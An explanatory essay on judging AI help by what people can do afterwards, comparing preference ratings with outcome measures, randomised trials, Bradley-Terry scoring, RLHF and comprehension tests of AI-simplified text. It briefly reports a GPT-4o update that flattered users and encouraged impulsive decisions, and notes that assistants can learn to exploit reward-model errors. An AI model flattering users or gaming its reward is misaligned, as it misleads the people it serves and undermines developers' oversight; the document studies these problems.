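# Judging AI help by what people can do after receiving it

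## What it means to judge help by its effect

People use AI systems to explain a contract, summarise a report, advise on a symptom or teach a child fractions. Developers and researchers can grade that help in two ways, which can lead to different conclusions. They can ask people which answer they prefer, or they can give people a task and see how well they do it after receiving the help.

In an invented example, two AI systems each write a one-page explanation of a long home insurance policy, and 70% of the people who see both prefer explanation A to explanation B. Researchers then give the policy to three new groups of 100 readers. One group also gets A, another also gets B, and the third gets only the policy. Each reader is asked whether the policy covers a flood described on a card. With only the policy, 55 readers answer correctly, barely more than the 50 expected from guessing. With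 A, 60 do, and with B, 75 do. Although most people preferred A, it added 5 correct answers per 100 readers, while B added 20. Perhaps A is short and friendly but leaves out the exclusion for rising groundwater, while B is duller but includes it.

The *recipient* is the person who receives the help and then attempts the task, or a language model standing in for that person. The 70% comes from *preference ratings*, in which people judge which answer is better, or how good one answer is, without testing what it enabled anyone to do. An *outcome measure* is a score for what the recipient does after receiving help. Here it is the number of correct answers, but elsewhere it could be sound decisions or minutes taken. Scoring the answers requires an *answer key*, the answers that researchers treat as correct, so someone must first determine from the policy's wording or a court's ruling whether the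 policy covers this flood. If the key is wrong, B's 75 measures agreement with an incorrect answer. The *comparison condition* is what the other group gets instead of the help being tested. Here that group gets nothing, but it could get a web search, an older model or a page written by a human expert.

### Uplift

*Uplift* is a difference between two averages:

uplift = expected score with the help − expected score in the comparison condition

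The uplift is 60 − 55 = 5 percentage points for A and 75 − 55 = 20 for B. It can be negative, as it would be if an explanation misled its readers. An average can also hide differences between readers. If an explanation helps half of them understand and confuses the other half, the average uplift may be zero.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" to "uplift" because "uplift" presupposes improvement. It also documents that organizations use "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human performance involved.

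Some studies report the effect of help as a ratio, and others report it as a difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates tests of whether AI helps people towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One entry, a study of 57 novices, reports that accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI. Another compared the average scores of teams that had a language model and the web with those of teams that had only the web, and found no significant difference. Readers can't compare these results directly. A ratio makes help look more effective when few people succeed without it. If 2 people in 100 succeed alone and 8 succeed with help, the uplift is fourfold as a ratio but 6 points as a difference. Explanation B has a difference of 20 points but a ratio of only 1.36.

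There is also a case against relying on a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined and, after a trial run with volunteers, recommends prioritizing a rich description of how AI changes people's work over a formal statistical test. That seems reasonable for laboratory work, where how someone fails may matter more than how often. It is less persuasive for a question about flood cover that thousands of people could each answer in a minute.

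### Random assignment

A reader can see the flood question for the first time only once, either with the explanation or without it. Researchers therefore can't observe uplift in a single person. They estimate it by comparing people who got the explanation with people who didn't, and the estimate becomes less reliable the more the two groups differ in other ways.

Suppose readers of the insurance policy choose for themselves whether to open an explanation. Half are careful and would answer correctly 70% of the time unaided, while the other half hurry and would manage 40%, which gives the 55% average in the example. Only the careful half open the explanation, and they learn nothing from it. Readers with the explanation score 70% and readers without it score 40%, so it appears to raise scores by 30 points when it has no effect. Useful help can also look harmful if confused readers are the ones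 who ask for it. Assigning readers at random puts roughly equal shares of careful and hurried people in both groups, and also balances differences that nobody thought to measure. Apart from chance, any remaining gap in scores then comes from the assignment.

A lottery decides who is offered help, but it doesn't stop the others from finding help elsewhere. If 20 typical members of the no-explanation group come across B on their own, that group's expected score rises from 55 to 59 and B's measured uplift shrinks from 20 points to 16, although B is as good as before. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, warns that participants assigned to work without AI may open a commercial chatbot after hours, and that search engines now include AI anyway. Some researchers therefore restrict the no-AI group to something like "2023 level online resources".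 The groups must also match in everything except the help. If readers of B also get a better-designed web page, nobody can tell the explanation's effect from the page's.

### The comparison condition

The invented trial could include a fourth group, whose readers get a page by a human insurance broker. If 72 of those 100 readers answer correctly, the same explanations from A and B have uplifts of minus 12 and 3 points when measured against the broker's page.

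*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, an online platform provided one of three kinds of help, chosen at random: a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. On the first question of the next topic, pupils succeeded 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's uplift is 10 points over hints, which is close to certain, and 5.5 points over human tutors, which is only likely because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted and changed about a quarter of them, so these results are for a supervised AI. Because every pupil got some kind of help, the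 trial did not measure uplift over no help.

The choice of comparison also determines which part of the help is being measured. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients on a plate. Some participants had no AI, some saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the third group with the first measures the combined effect of the recommendation and explanation, while comparing it with the second measures the effect of adding the explanation.

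The right comparison depends on the decision being made. An insurer that now sends customers only the policy will want to know B's 20-point figure, while one that already pays brokers to explain policies will find the 3-point figure more useful.

### Preference ratings in training

Developers use preference ratings to train models as well as to grade them, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) laid out the recipe that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as canonical. Developers first train a language model on example answers so that it follows instructions. People then compare answers to the same request; at OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per request. Developers use these rankings to train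 a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would choose. It gives any new answer a single score. Finally, developers have the assistant write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant near its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and an assistant can learn to exploit its errors. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In the insurance example, training on the 70% vote would lead the reward model to score A above B, and the assistant to write more pages like A.

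Ouyang and colleagues wanted a helpful model, meaning one that helps users "solve their task", but their main metric was what the contractors preferred. They acknowledged that the contractors had not written the requests and could misjudge what the users wanted. OpenAI later partly addressed this by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's own users. But a click records the user's opinion of the answer, not what the user then did with it. Opinions may also respond to features that people never mention when asked what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) found that features such as length and formatting were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based measures of the qualities in its survey.

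Checking the AI's answers doesn't show whether they helped anyone either. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of test questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer training method that Lambert describes, improves performance in areas where a program can check the answer. Both grade the model's answers, but an explanation can be correct in every line and still leave its reader unable to work out whether the policy covers the flood.

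### Understanding, assisted performance and lasting ability

"What people can do" covers at least three things. To test *understanding*, a researcher asks readers of explanation B how the policy treats a burst pipe compared with a rising river. To test *performance with the help at hand*, the researcher leaves the assistant open while a customer decides whether to file a claim. The customer may do very well by copying its advice without understanding any of it. To test *ability after the help is gone*, the researcher has the customer work unaided, perhaps a month later and with a different insurer's policy.

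Help can improve pupils' answers to the question in front of them much more than their later unaided work, as it did in the classroom trial. When pupils retried a mathematics question right after receiving help, 91.2% of those with a human tutor got it right, against 65.4% of those given a hint, a gap of almost 26 points. On the next topic, which they started without help, the gap was 4.5 points. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the later question covered new material and the earlier one was multiple choice, so a pupil who ruled out their first wrong answer and guessed would have been right a third of the time. Even so, judging by the second attempts alone would have greatly overestimated how much better tutoring prepared pupils for the next topic than hints did.

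### Real tasks and cheaper substitutes

Researchers on automatic summarisation made a similar distinction long before chatbots. In *Summarization from medical documents*, Afantenos, Karkaletsis and Stamatopoulos separate *intrinsic* evaluation, which judges a summary without regard to its purpose, for example by its readability or its resemblance to an ideal summary, from *extrinsic* evaluation, which judges it by how well it serves a task. In one extrinsic test, people answer questions after reading either the summary or the full document, and the summary does well if the two sets of answers are similar. One problem with intrinsic evaluation is that people seldom agree on the ideal summary.

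For explanations, the standard reference is Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They were writing about explanations of a machine-learning model's own behaviour, and complained that the field relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of test:

- *Application-grounded* tests put real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or pupils who received homework hints sit a test afterwards. An important baseline is how well explanations written by humans do the same job.
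- *Human-grounded* tests keep the people and simplify the task. Lay participants might read an explanation and predict what the model will output, or say what would have to change for it to output something else.
- *Functionally grounded* tests use no people. Researchers score a formal property that they take as a sign of a good explanation, such as how few factors a model relies on.

Each step down the list saves money and time but adds an assumption. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the property in question, and they wanted results at each level to inform the others. Their simplified tests included showing people two explanations and asking which is of higher quality. On this scheme, a preference rating is a cheap substitute for a real task and, like any substitute, needs evidence that it tracks performance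 on the real task.

Researchers have been slow to supply such evidence. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Their search identified only 128, or 0.7%, that had tested their explanations with people. That is probably an undercount, because the search looked for particular phrases in titles and abstracts. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated with users. Many of the 128 papers' studies did little more than ask participants whether an explanation seemed explainable.

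Defenders of preference ratings argue that people can judge an answer to almost any request, including the many that have no answer key. Those who favour comprehension tests reply that an explanation works only if readers can answer questions about what it explains. Researchers who study decisions look at the choice a person makes with AI advice, and ask whether the two together do better than either alone and whether the person catches the AI's mistakes. Others would test people after taking the AI away, since help can raise a person's score while they have it without making them more capable afterward. Some would replace the human recipient with a language model, which can take the same test thousands of times at little cost.

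## The case for asking people which answer they prefer

People ask AI systems for condolence letters, bedtime stories and advice about a difficult sister-in-law. Nobody can write an answer key for these requests, so developers need someone to judge the answers in order to improve them. When xAI announced Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it described style, personality and helpfulness as "non-verifiable" training targets. Other AI models graded the answers during training. xAI then compared the new model with its predecessor on live traffic for two weeks, hiding which model had written each answer. The new model won 64.78% of the comparisons, according to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*.

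Other laboratories give preferences a similar role. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several training rewards, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Before launching a model, OpenAI also tests it with a small number of users and looks at their clicks, their choices between paired answers and how much they use it. NVIDIA still included an RLHF stage in the training recipe of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), and took part of that stage's data from votes on a public leaderboard.

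LMArena is a leaderboard that researchers at UC Berkeley started in 2023 and renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or declines to vote. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 talk by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and in June 2025 the company wrote that human preferences are "essential to building better AI". Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in arguing for this method, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

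### From votes to scores

A leaderboard turns millions of separate choices into one ranking, and a reward model turns them into a score for a single answer. Both commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for experiments in which people compare two things at a time. It gives each competitor a score *s* and assumes that A's chance of beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

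P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function. With equal scores, A wins half the time, and as A's lead grows its chance of winning approaches 100%. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in scores that corresponds to a win rate *p*:

s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the insurance example, 70% of people preferred explanation A, so the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Grok 4.1's win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.61, and a 90% win rate to 2.2. Only differences between scores matter. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes how the leaderboard stretches and shifts its scores to resemble chess ratings, which it calls "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale, a 70% win rate is a lead of about 147 points.

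The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose B beats a third explanation, C, 60% of the time, which is a gap of 0.41. The gap between A and C should then be 0.85 + 0.41 = 1.26, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. Assuming that gaps add in this way lets a leaderboard rank 54 models without collecting many votes on each of the 1,431 possible pairings. Arena's *FAQ* gives efficient computation as one reason for choosing Bradley-Terry.

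Real votes never fit the formula exactly, so the software finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable, which is the same calculation as logistic regression. It also reports a margin of error for each score. In an example table in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's o3 scores 1079.4 (interval 1072.9 to 1085.9) and a version of GPT-4o scores 1078.1 (interval 1071.3 to 1084.9). Because these intervals overlap almost entirely, the votes don't establish which of the two models people prefer.

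To build a reward model, developers replace the fixed score of each competitor with a neural network that reads a request and an answer and produces a number. During training, the network receives a penalty of −ln P for each vote, where P is the probability it gave to the answer that the person chose. If it scores A 0.85 higher than B, the penalty is 0.36 for a vote for A and 1.20 for a vote for B. When 70% of the votes go to A, this gap gives the lowest average penalty. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a network trained this way on about 5 million votes from Arena, after its developers filtered out careless voters and poor requests.

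A Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently people choose one answer, not how much better that answer is. If A and B were identical except for a spelling mistake in B, nearly everyone might choose A, and the gap would be enormous. The gap also hides divisions among raters. A 70% vote for A could come from raters who lean mildly towards it, or from two groups with opposite and firmly held tastes. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticise RLHF because it compresses diverse preferences into a single number, and a model trained on that number may serve people with less common tastes badly.

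Developers can recover some of the lost detail. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA had each pair of answers in its HelpSteer3 dataset rated from −3 to 3, a scale that separates a slight preference from a strong one. Arena adds terms for style to its scoring formula to estimate how a model would do if its answers matched its rival's in length and formatting. This adjustment requires judgment, since a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful.

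### Requests without an answer key

Ratings have their clearest advantage where no correct answer exists. In the instructions for its voting tool, NVIDIA recommends votes for subjective questions, such as which of two captions reads better, and an automatic metric where there is a known truth. *StoryAlign* (2026) makes the same distinction in training. Rewards from automatic checkers have driven progress in mathematics and programming, but stories have no standard solution, so researchers who want to reward good stories have used human choices instead, including a collection of 43,827 labelled pairs drawn from Reddit.

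A developer could ask another AI model to judge the stories, but AI judges have their own biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study in which a judge preferred the style typical of AI text to the less predictable writing of human authors. In the paper's own experiments, some trained judges given scrambled text kept choosing whichever answer appeared in a particular position.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI taste with human responses on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked each by its votes against other answers to the same question. They then asked language models to write answers at different levels of popularity. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification to the answers meant to be more popular. Among the real answers, the more popular ones tended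 to have more emotional appeal and memorable expression, and slightly less explicit reasoning. A rule learned from the models' answers was useless for predicting the popularity of real ones, with rank correlations between −0.04 and −0.10. Votes on these sites measure engagement, and an engaging answer may be a poor guide to action. Still, a developer who relied on the models to learn what readers respond to would have been misled.

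### Aims that a test designer misses

The insurance trial in the previous section tested whether readers could say if a policy covered a flood. Some people open that explanation for other reasons. One wants to know whether to cancel the policy, another needs a sentence to quote to a landlord, and a third wants to know whom to call after a burglary. Each can judge whether an answer serves their own purpose, which the test's designer never asked about. Unlike OpenAI's early contractors, LMArena's voters judge answers to their own requests. The company argues that these voters include experts whom labelling firms couldn't hire.

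Even a well-chosen test covers only a small part of what help is for. A good explanation of an insurance policy should be accurate, complete, short enough to finish, and calm enough not to frighten someone whose kitchen has flooded. A rater weighs all of these qualities in a single choice, whereas a test designer would have to measure each one separately and then decide how many correct answers a minute of reading time is worth.

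The same breadth can make preference ratings hide a specific failure. The image model's developers found that their preference reward captured composition and general visual quality but did not explicitly check whether a picture contained what the user had asked for. They added one reward for including the requested content and another for leaving out unwanted additions. These rewards tested for qualities that could be listed in advance, while the preference votes covered the rest.

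Angelopoulos makes a political version of the argument, comparing participation in Arena to democracy because voting "allows us to represent people". If AI companies are going to shape how a billion people get advice, it seems better for users to have some say in what counts as a good answer than for a few test designers to decide. But Arena's voters are whoever chooses to visit, so they represent the wider public only as far as they resemble it. HUMAINE, a rival leaderboard run by the research company Prolific, recruits a demographically representative sample for this reason.

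### What a comparison costs

Reading two 500-word pages takes about four minutes, so a rater's choice between explanations A and B would cost about $1.33 at an illustrative wage of $20 an hour. Arena pays its voters nothing. Nobody has to write questions, establish the right answers or follow the reader afterwards. Results also arrive quickly. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, more than 2,000 people in the UK and US compared them with other models in nearly 2,900 blind conversations within a day.

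Careful ratings cost much more. To compare the personalities of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the data-labelling company Surge AI paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations about subjects such as sensitive life advice. Neither side knew which model was which. The evaluators talked to both models and applied 13 labels, which took 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation. At the same illustrative wage, that is nearly $18 a comparison and $15,000 for the study, before any fees, so a short comprehension test could easily be cheaper.

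The saving is more dependable in training, where developers need a grade for each of many thousands of answers. A comprehension trial needs a separate group of readers for each explanation, but one rater can compare both. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade on 82,000 pairs of answers, some of which included a deliberately bad answer written by a stronger model. Repeating the insurance trial for every pair, with 100 readers per answer, would take 16.4 million readers. A developer could use far fewer by testing one reader per answer and letting a reward model average out the noise, but would still need an answer key for each request.

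Developers can also reuse ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used an existing public reward model for its RLHF stage instead of paying for new human judgments. It had to choose requests carefully, and left out those with complicated sets of instructions because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met them. When it trained on another set of varied requests, the assistant got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

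### How often raters agree

In the early OpenAI work by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Some disagreement is expected, because the method is meant to record differences in preference. If 70% of people truly prefer answer A, two people picked at random will make the same choice only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even if neither makes a mistake. Raters would agree 73% of the time if every pair of answers split them about 84 to 16.

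Such splits also limit how well anything can predict a single person's choice. If raters divide 84 to 16, even a perfect forecast of the majority's choice will match an individual's only 84% of the time. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an automatic quality score for AI systems that watch someone cook or tidy a room and offer guidance. The score matched participants' preferences 78.5% of the time. This figure measures agreement between the score and people, on a different task from the contractors', but it suggests that preferences are regular enough to predict.

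However, agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. If explanation A leaves out the exclusion for rising groundwater and none of them notices, they may all prefer A. More votes would narrow the margin of error around A's score but wouldn't help anyone discover the omission.

### What the rater must be able to tell

The case for ratings depends on people being able to tell, when they rate an answer, whether it will help them. Economists distinguish between goods whose quality buyers can judge before paying, goods they can judge only after use, and goods they may never be able to judge. A bedtime story is close to the first kind, since the parent can read it and know whether it will do. An explanation of flood cover belongs to the second, because its faults may appear only when the insurer rejects a claim. Some medical advice belongs to the third, because a patient who recovers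 may never learn whether the advice helped.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users in the trial before launch had seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It began withdrawing the update within days of launch. The users may have reported their preferences accurately, but ratings given during the trial could not reflect what would happen to someone who acted on months of such encouragement.

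A defender of ratings can reply that the solution is to ask people later, once the insurer has settled the claim or the user has lived with the decision. That would require a weaker assumption, but it would lose the speed that makes ratings attractive, and many people would not come back to answer. For AI agents that carry out long tasks, Arena now supplements its votes by measuring whether the agent completed the task and how often it made things up.

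## The case for testing what readers have understood

Readers can feel well informed without having understood what they read. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, people read a long, medium or short version of a consent form and then answered 14 questions about it. Readers of the medium form got 79.3% right, compared with 65.7% for the long form and 69.3% for the short one. Yet about 95% of each group felt well informed. Asking people only whether they felt informed would not have shown which form they understood best.

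The trial was not about AI, but AI-written text raises the same problem, and researchers still often rely on readers' impressions. Neither of the main outcomes in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, tests what a reader has understood. One was people's ratings, and the other was readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length.

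### Building a test

In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested nine automatic systems that rewrite English text in simpler words. They used 60 paragraphs from newspaper articles that a language-teaching website had published in both original and simplified forms. Each paragraph came with three multiple-choice questions, designed so that readers could not answer them by guessing or by matching words. Each of 112 native English speakers read six paragraphs, all in the same version: the original, the human simplification or the output of one of the nine systems. A version's score was the share of questions its readers answered correctly.

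Wrong answers also showed how much readers had understood. One wrong option reflected a plausible misreading of the relevant passage, another showed that the reader had noticed something elsewhere in the paragraph, and a third showed no sign of understanding. Agrawal and Carpuat added a fifth option for questions that readers could not answer from the text. Without it, they could not have distinguished between a reader misunderstanding a fact and a system deleting it.

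Readers of the original texts answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for the human simplifications, 76.1% for the best system and 74.4% for ChatGPT. For the worst system, which deleted and invented material, the figure was 20.5%. Even with the best systems, readers marked about 14% of questions as unanswerable. But they also marked 12% to 14% of questions about the human-written texts as unanswerable, so much of that figure probably reflects hard questions and cautious readers.

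The simplifications written by people did not raise scores, because the participants were native speakers who could already read the originals. The study therefore measured whether rewriting preserved the meaning. To find out whether rewriting helps people who struggle with English, researchers would have to recruit such people.

### Translations and summaries

Testing what readers have understood is a much older method than chatbots. *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (Forcada, Scarton and colleagues, 2018) traces its use on machine translation back to 1993, when researchers ran standard English exams through translation software and gave the translations to Japanese readers. Comprehension questionnaires are expensive because the comparison group needs a professional translation, and someone has to write the questions and often mark the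 answers by hand.

Gap-filling removes most of that work. Software deletes words from a professionally translated sentence, and readers try to restore them using the machine translation as a hint. Filling the gap in "In 2011, ___ was the president of the Green Party" is much like answering a question about who led the party. In the 2018 study, 60 people filled 58% of the gaps when they had a machine translation and 19% when they didn't, taking about a minute per problem.

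Forcada and colleagues also gave readers conventional questionnaires about the same documents. The same translation system came last of four under both methods, but Google came first on the questionnaires and Bing came first on gap-filling. Most differences between systems were too small to distinguish from chance, so although both methods could show that machine translation helped, neither was much use for choosing between two decent systems.

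What counts as understanding a text depends on the task. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) gave graduate students either news articles or summaries of them and asked them to answer questions, assign topic labels and judge how similar two articles were. Summaries cut the time by about 60% for the first two tasks and 42% for the third. Topic labelling was about as accurate with summaries as with full articles. But on questions written from the articles, the share of answers that exactly matched the key fell from 51% with full articles to 24% with summaries. Summaries by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, ranked second for topic labelling and second to last for answering questions, because they conveyed the main point and left out the details.

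### Questions that measure something else

Most people could guess that a home insurance policy covers fire, so a question about fire would reveal little about an explanation of the policy. *Readability Research* (2021) describes comprehension as a standard measure without a standard instrument, and suggests removing questions that people in a pilot can answer without the passage. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, turn this check into a score:

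text informativity = accuracy with the text − accuracy when guessing without it

Säuberli and Clematide had six German speakers guess the answers to questions about news articles, then read the articles and answer again. A question's score was the rise in the percentage of correct answers, so one that people got right 70% of the time before reading and 90% after scored only 20 points. Questions by human writers scored 29 points, those by GPT-4 scored 26 and those by Llama 2, an older Meta model, scored 19. The models' questions were easier to guess because they were more often about widely known events and less often about details specific to the article. Yet the same six people rated GPT-4's questions "perfect" most often. They seem to have noticed whether a question had a clear answer but not whether anyone needed the article to find it.

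A test can also favour one version of a text. Pu and colleagues wrote one set of questions from full articles and another from human-written summaries. On the first set, article readers matched the answer key 51% of the time and summary readers 27%. On the second set the order reversed, with article readers at 32% and summary readers at 54%. Some article readers gave answers that the article supported but the summary did not contain, and these answers were marked wrong. The safest course is to write the questions from the source before seeing any of the versions being tested.

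Researchers must also decide whether to let readers look back at the text. Readers who can look back may search for a phrase from the question without reading the rest, but if they can't, the test partly measures memory. The right choice depends on how people will use the text. A policyholder can reread an insurance policy, while a patient may have to remember a doctor's warning.

### Google's trial of simplified text

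In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini, Google's language model, could make difficult writing easier for the general public to understand. In pilots, people given long texts had ended up searching them for information, and written answers had often been too brief to mark. The researchers therefore used 31 short excerpts on six subjects, each with two five-option questions. They wrote the questions without seeing Gemini's versions. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read the original, the simplified text or both, and to answer with or without the text in view. Nobody answered questions on a subject they had studied.

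Readers who could see the text while answering got 44.3% of questions right with the original versions and 48.2% with the simplified ones, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). When readers could not look back at the text, scores fell by up to about 9 points for both versions. The difference between versions stayed at about 4 points, so simplification did more than help people find the right sentence.

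The uplift varied widely by subject. It was 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Readers in the remaining two subjects, biology and literature with philosophy, must have done slightly worse with the simplified texts, by around 2 points on a rough calculation, for the overall average to be only 3.9. The drop could be due to chance, or Gemini could have distorted some of those texts. Guidroz and colleagues noticed that scores fell on some questions but could not tell which explanation was right.

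The largest gain on any question, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease. Gemini changed "gas exchange is impaired" to say that the lungs "cannot exchange gases properly". Across the trial, simplification tended to help most on questions that few readers of the original got right.

The participants were paid survey-takers with no particular reason to care about the material, which may be why they got fewer than half the questions right. People reading about their own diagnosis might try harder, and it is unclear whether they would gain more or less from simpler wording. The margin of error is based on the large number of readers and doesn't account for how few texts the study used. The striking biomedical result rests on ten questions about five excerpts, and five other excerpts might have produced a different figure.

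### Court opinions and medical documents

*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller test of GPT-4's summaries, run in July 2023. In it, 120 people each read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions. Each summary was written either by legal professionals from the website Justia or by GPT-4 for a reader aged about 12. With GPT-4's summaries, people correctly identified which side the ruling favoured about 80% of the time, which the paper reports as an 11% relative improvement. People also identified the area of law correctly 96% of the time, so that question was too easy to show a difference between the summaries. Prior knowledge may also have made the test less sensitive, because the 15 cases included the rulings on abortion and same-sex marriage, whose outcomes many Americans already knew.

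Simplification has had larger effects on medical documents. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) gave each of 576 patients at a German university hospital one document, either as a doctor had written it or as ChatGPT had simplified it. The same five questions followed either version. For a report on an MRI scan, patients answered 80.3% correctly with the simplified version and 53.7% with the original. Like Google's biomedical result, this suggests that simplification helps most when specialist vocabulary is the obstacle. However, the study used only one document of each type, and the researchers had checked ChatGPT's versions for omissions before patients saw them. Fewer patients also completed the comprehension questions (439) than the rating questions (473).

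A comparison between two versions can hide the fact that neither works. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* compared machine and professional translations of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. The 121 participants, most of whom rated their English as fair or worse, each read one version. Two questions tested whether they understood what the treatment was meant to achieve, and 10 of the 61 people who read a machine translation answered both correctly, as did 9 of the 60 who read a professional one. The machine translations did about as well as the professional ones, but about five in six readers in each group had not shown that they understood the aim of the treatment.

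### A chatbot and a personalised summary

In these studies, everyone given the same version read the same words. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested help that adapts to its reader. Fifty people without medical training each read six summaries of medical research. The first three were plain-language summaries that experts had written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For the other three, which covered different research, participants first asked a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least three questions. The model then wrote each participant a summary based on the conversation.

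Comprehension averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. The expert summaries were a demanding comparison because readers in an earlier study by Guo and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, had understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones.

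The study's main weakness is that participants always read the expert summaries first. By the time they used the chatbot, they had already answered three rounds of questions and may have learned what to look for. Chan and colleagues fixed the order because they feared that practice with a chatbot would improve people's later reading. Scores did not rise steadily over the first three summaries but jumped when participants began using the chatbot, which is some evidence against a practice effect. Giving half the participants the reverse order would have been a stronger check.

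The two conditions also differed in more than personalisation. One included a conversation with a chatbot, and its summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398. The study therefore supports the combination of chatbot and summary but does not show which part helped.

Some conversations may have done harm. Chan and colleagues read the conversations of the five people whose scores had dropped by more than one point. In one, the chatbot described what health programmes in childcare usually include, although the research had found that such programmes had little or no effect on children's diet or activity. The participant then chose answers that contradicted the findings. Another person asked only what medical terms meant and later missed questions about the results.

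Chan and colleagues also checked for invented claims and reinforced prejudice, but in summaries by five models that participants had not read. When GPT-5.2 was given a reader's profile, the score for how well medical literature supported its added explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the unsupported explanations may still have been true, because the automatic checker compared each claim with only five excerpts from the literature. Few summaries reinforced bias against protected groups. The highest rate was 6.5%, from a small model given the reader's life story, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 produced none. These figures are rough, because the AI judge of bias agreed with the majority of human reviewers only 60% of the time.

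### What correct answers leave out

A reader can fully understand a text that is false. If a doctor's report names the wrong kidney and ChatGPT simplifies it faithfully, a patient may answer every question about it correctly and still be misinformed. An answer key based on the source can reveal errors that the AI introduced, but only if the questions cover them. For example, scores will not fall if the AI invents a side effect and no question is about side effects.

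Readers can also answer questions correctly and still come away with a slanted impression. Ash and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to persuade readers to agree with the court's reasoning, because earlier drafts contained added counterarguments and commentary. Someone could read the result and correctly report how the court ruled without learning that the other side had a serious case.

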